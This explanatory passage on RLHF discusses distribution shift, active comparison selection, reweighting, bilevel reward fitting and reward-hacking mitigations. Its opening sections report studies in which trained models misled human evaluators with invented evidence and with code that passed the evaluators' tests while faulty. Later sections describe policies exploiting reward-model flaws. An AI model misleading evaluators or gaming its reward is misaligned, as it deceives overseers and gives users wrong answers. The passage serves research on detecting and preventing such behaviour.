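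In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, a general one fitted to preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and one fitted to judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten.

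| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings. The figures for wrong answers come only from tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failed tasks can't explain them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the figures either.

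The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of. In one example, its program passed the evaluator's tests and the original model's program failed them, even though the original's passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. Training on actual correctness instead made the models more accurate, and they misled people far less often.

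In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the set-up. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models saw no story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The language model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was the main way to raise its score. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out intentionally to represent evaluators with limited time.

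Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the learned reward rose with it. They then shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the learned reward rose. So the shortened stories explain why the model learned so little, but they can't be the only reason the original model got worse.

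The re-examination did not repeat the human study, and it reran only one of the three settings. In the programming experiment, about a third of the problems were also cut short, and a 384-token limit on answers may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun that experiment without these faults. The original study still shows that people approve more wrong answers after a policy has trained on a reward that can't detect errors, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real. They note that production systems trained on users' ratings have learned to mislead people, and they distinguish this from training on paid annotators' judgements.

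### Relabelling, and choosing what to label

Relabelling at intervals, as Wolf and colleagues did, keeps reward learning and policy optimisation separate and changes only their schedule. It requires more human labour and repeated training. Its main weakness, as the earlier example shows, is that new labels don't help with outputs the policy has stopped producing.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much the schedule matters. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in four ways:

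- offline, with every comparison taken from the starting model
- periodically, with a new round every 25,600 comparisons and both models retrained from their starting points
- online, with small updates to both models after every 64 comparisons
- online, with the algorithm also choosing which answers to compare.

Offline training did worst. With chosen comparisons, the model needed fewer than 20,000 to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. The researchers predict that a million chosen comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but their offline data stop at 200,000, so the prediction extrapolates 5,000-fold. The experiments also used a large reward model instead of people throughout, both to make the comparisons and to judge the results. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real people's choices don't.

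Shorter periods improve periodic training but mean more retraining from scratch, and small online updates avoid this cost. Earlier online methods, however, tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the policy update. For each pair of answers, the update raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's probability that people would prefer that answer to the other, and ε is a small positive number. If p is 0.73 for the better answer, the two signals without ε are 0.23 and −0.23. With ε = 0.02, they would be 0.25 and −0.21, so training encourages good answers slightly more than it discourages bad ones. The researchers also tried updating the policy on new comparisons without any reward model. This beat offline RLHF but fell well short of their online method, so a separate reward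 model was useful even when feedback arrived continuously.

The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in every pair people would prefer, and people compare the pair on which these predictions vary most. This is not necessarily the pair whose answers are most evenly matched. If every network gives an answer a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero. If half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a human choice will show which half is closer to the truth. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The added networks increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

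In the three-round example, this could help at the start. Sixteen answers from the reference policy have a 15% chance of including B, so if the networks disagreed about B, people would compare it about 15 times in the first round instead of twice. After that round, the policy writes B so rarely that even 16 answers would include it only about 0.2% of the time. Disagreement among the networks is also only a rough guide to how informative a comparison would be. Christiano and colleagues chose clips by a similar rule with three reward models, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

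Developers can also train the policy to try outputs whose reward is uncertain. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that standard online RLHF relies on the policy's randomness to produce new outputs. Optimistic methods add a bonus for uncertainty, but many need too much computation for large language models. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that regret under one such method grows at most polynomially with the problem's parameters. The opposite approach, pessimism, protects a policy from overrated outputs. A developer may want both, using optimism to choose which outputs people judge and pessimism to train the policy that users will get.

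### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues reduce distribution shift without any new labels. Their method gives more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. If both answers came from the reference policy, the weight of a comparison is

w = π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) / (π₀(y⁺|x) π₀(y⁻|x)).

The probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The weighted loss, averaged over the old data, equals the loss on comparisons of the current policy's answers.

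In the summary example, suppose the current policy writes 400-word summaries 45% of the time and 500-word summaries another 45%. A comparison of 400 with 500 words has a weight of 81, a comparison of 100 with 200 words has a weight of 1/81, and the other comparisons of different lengths keep a weight of 1. With unlimited data, the best fit changes from adding 0.38 points per 100 words to subtracting 0.38, which is right for the current policy.

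The large weights are a problem when data is limited. In 1,000 comparisons, only about five would be between 400 and 500 words, but they would carry 69% of the total weight given to comparisons of different lengths. The researchers prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. With a maximum weight of 81, the usual kinds of model would need about 6,600 times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee as with equal weights.

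In their language model experiments, they therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. A weight of 81 becomes 1.004 and a weight of a million becomes 1.014, so the correction is slight unless probabilities have changed enormously. They also retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, and then measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

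On summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the method reached a win rate of 73.6% against the dataset's reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The gains on a chatbot task were only 3 to 4 points. In a separate test of the method's parts, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but moving the KL penalty's starting point raised PPO to 67.5% without any reweighting. About two thirds of the improvement in that test therefore came from letting the policy move further. The rest may be real, but each figure in the test comes from a single run.

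Reweighting keeps the two stages separate, although each retraining of the reward model depends on the current policy. It needs no new labels, but developers must know how likely the original policy was to write each answer, so it doesn't suit comparisons collected from unknown models. It also can't correct errors caused by unlucky or misguided choices. In the three-round example, it would give C's two misleading comparisons more weight.

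### Two-level training

The methods described so far react to changes in the policy after they happen. Two-level, or bilevel, training takes them into account while fitting the reward. The usual loss averages over a fixed dataset, whereas the two-level loss is

L(r̂) = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))], with both answers drawn from π_r̂,

where π_r̂ is the optimal policy for r̂. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) states RLHF in this form. A change to r̂ now alters the loss in two ways. It changes the predictions for each pair of answers, and it changes which pairs the policy writes. According to the formula for the optimal policy, raising an answer's score by a small amount δ raises the logarithm of its probability by about (1 − π_r̂(y|x)) · δ/β. *SAIL* (2024) argues that most online methods ignore this effect and therefore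 suffer from distribution shift.

This loss can also reward the wrong thing when used alone. Suppose answers A and B are each worth 2, C is worth 0, the reference policy generates each answer a third of the time, and β is 1.

| | Correct reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward for A and B | 2 | 0.9 |
| Learned reward for C | 0 | 0 |
| Share of C after training | 6% | 17% |
| Two-level loss | 0.654 | 0.624 |
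| Average intended reward | 1.87 | 1.66 |

The wrong reward has the lower loss because it makes the policy write more bad answers. People are equally likely to choose A or B, so no reward model can predict that choice, but their choices between a good answer and the bad answer, C, are fairly predictable. Fitting the reward this way so favours policies whose outputs are easy to compare, unless the developer adds something to prevent it.

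The main drawback is the amount of computation, because finding π_r̂ exactly would take a complete run of policy optimisation for every change to the reward model. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) identifies this inner problem as the main technical difficulty. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) notes that such two-level problems are generally intractable without further assumptions. Under such assumptions, it derives how many samples RLHF needs in multi-step tasks when the policy shifts the data, and describes this as the first such result. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) extends the approach to safety by fitting separate models of reward and harm, using preferences about the policy that earns the most reward within a limit on harm.

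Two-level training still uses two models, but their objectives are no longer separate because the reward model's loss depends on the policy. A developer therefore can't evaluate a reward model without specifying which policy it will train.

### Updating the policy and the reward together

Some recent systems update the reward during policy training without solving a two-level problem. *Cooper* (2025) trains a policy and a reward model side by side on tasks with reference answers. It combines fixed rules, which are precise, with a learned reward model, which handles answers in unexpected forms better. The combination worked considerably better than either alone, and updating the reward model during training reduced how much the policy exploited that model's errors. The policy and reward model remain separate networks. The updates depend on other language models instead of people, so the reward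 model may learn those models' mistakes.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a system which generates all its own rewards often fails to develop a reliable judge without human preference data. Even when the judge adapts, it and the policy may settle on a new and less visible form of reward hacking. This risk is greatest when the same network serves as both, as in DeepSeek-V4. In the three-round example, a judge that learns only from the current policy's outputs gets no data that would change its assessment of B.

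Other systems leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize. From time to time during training, a language model reads the policy's answers and writes penalties for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every new answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and ended with better results.

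Without the penalties, the bad habits spread to most of the policy's answers and even into its reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. The penalties still helped after Baldo and colleagues had retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, which suggests that retraining it once is not enough. This method keeps reward learning and policy optimisation mostly separate, since the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains and people can read each correction. But it requires paying for a language model to judge every answer, and that model can penalise only the faults it detects. It could miss a well-argued wrong answer for the same reasons that people do.
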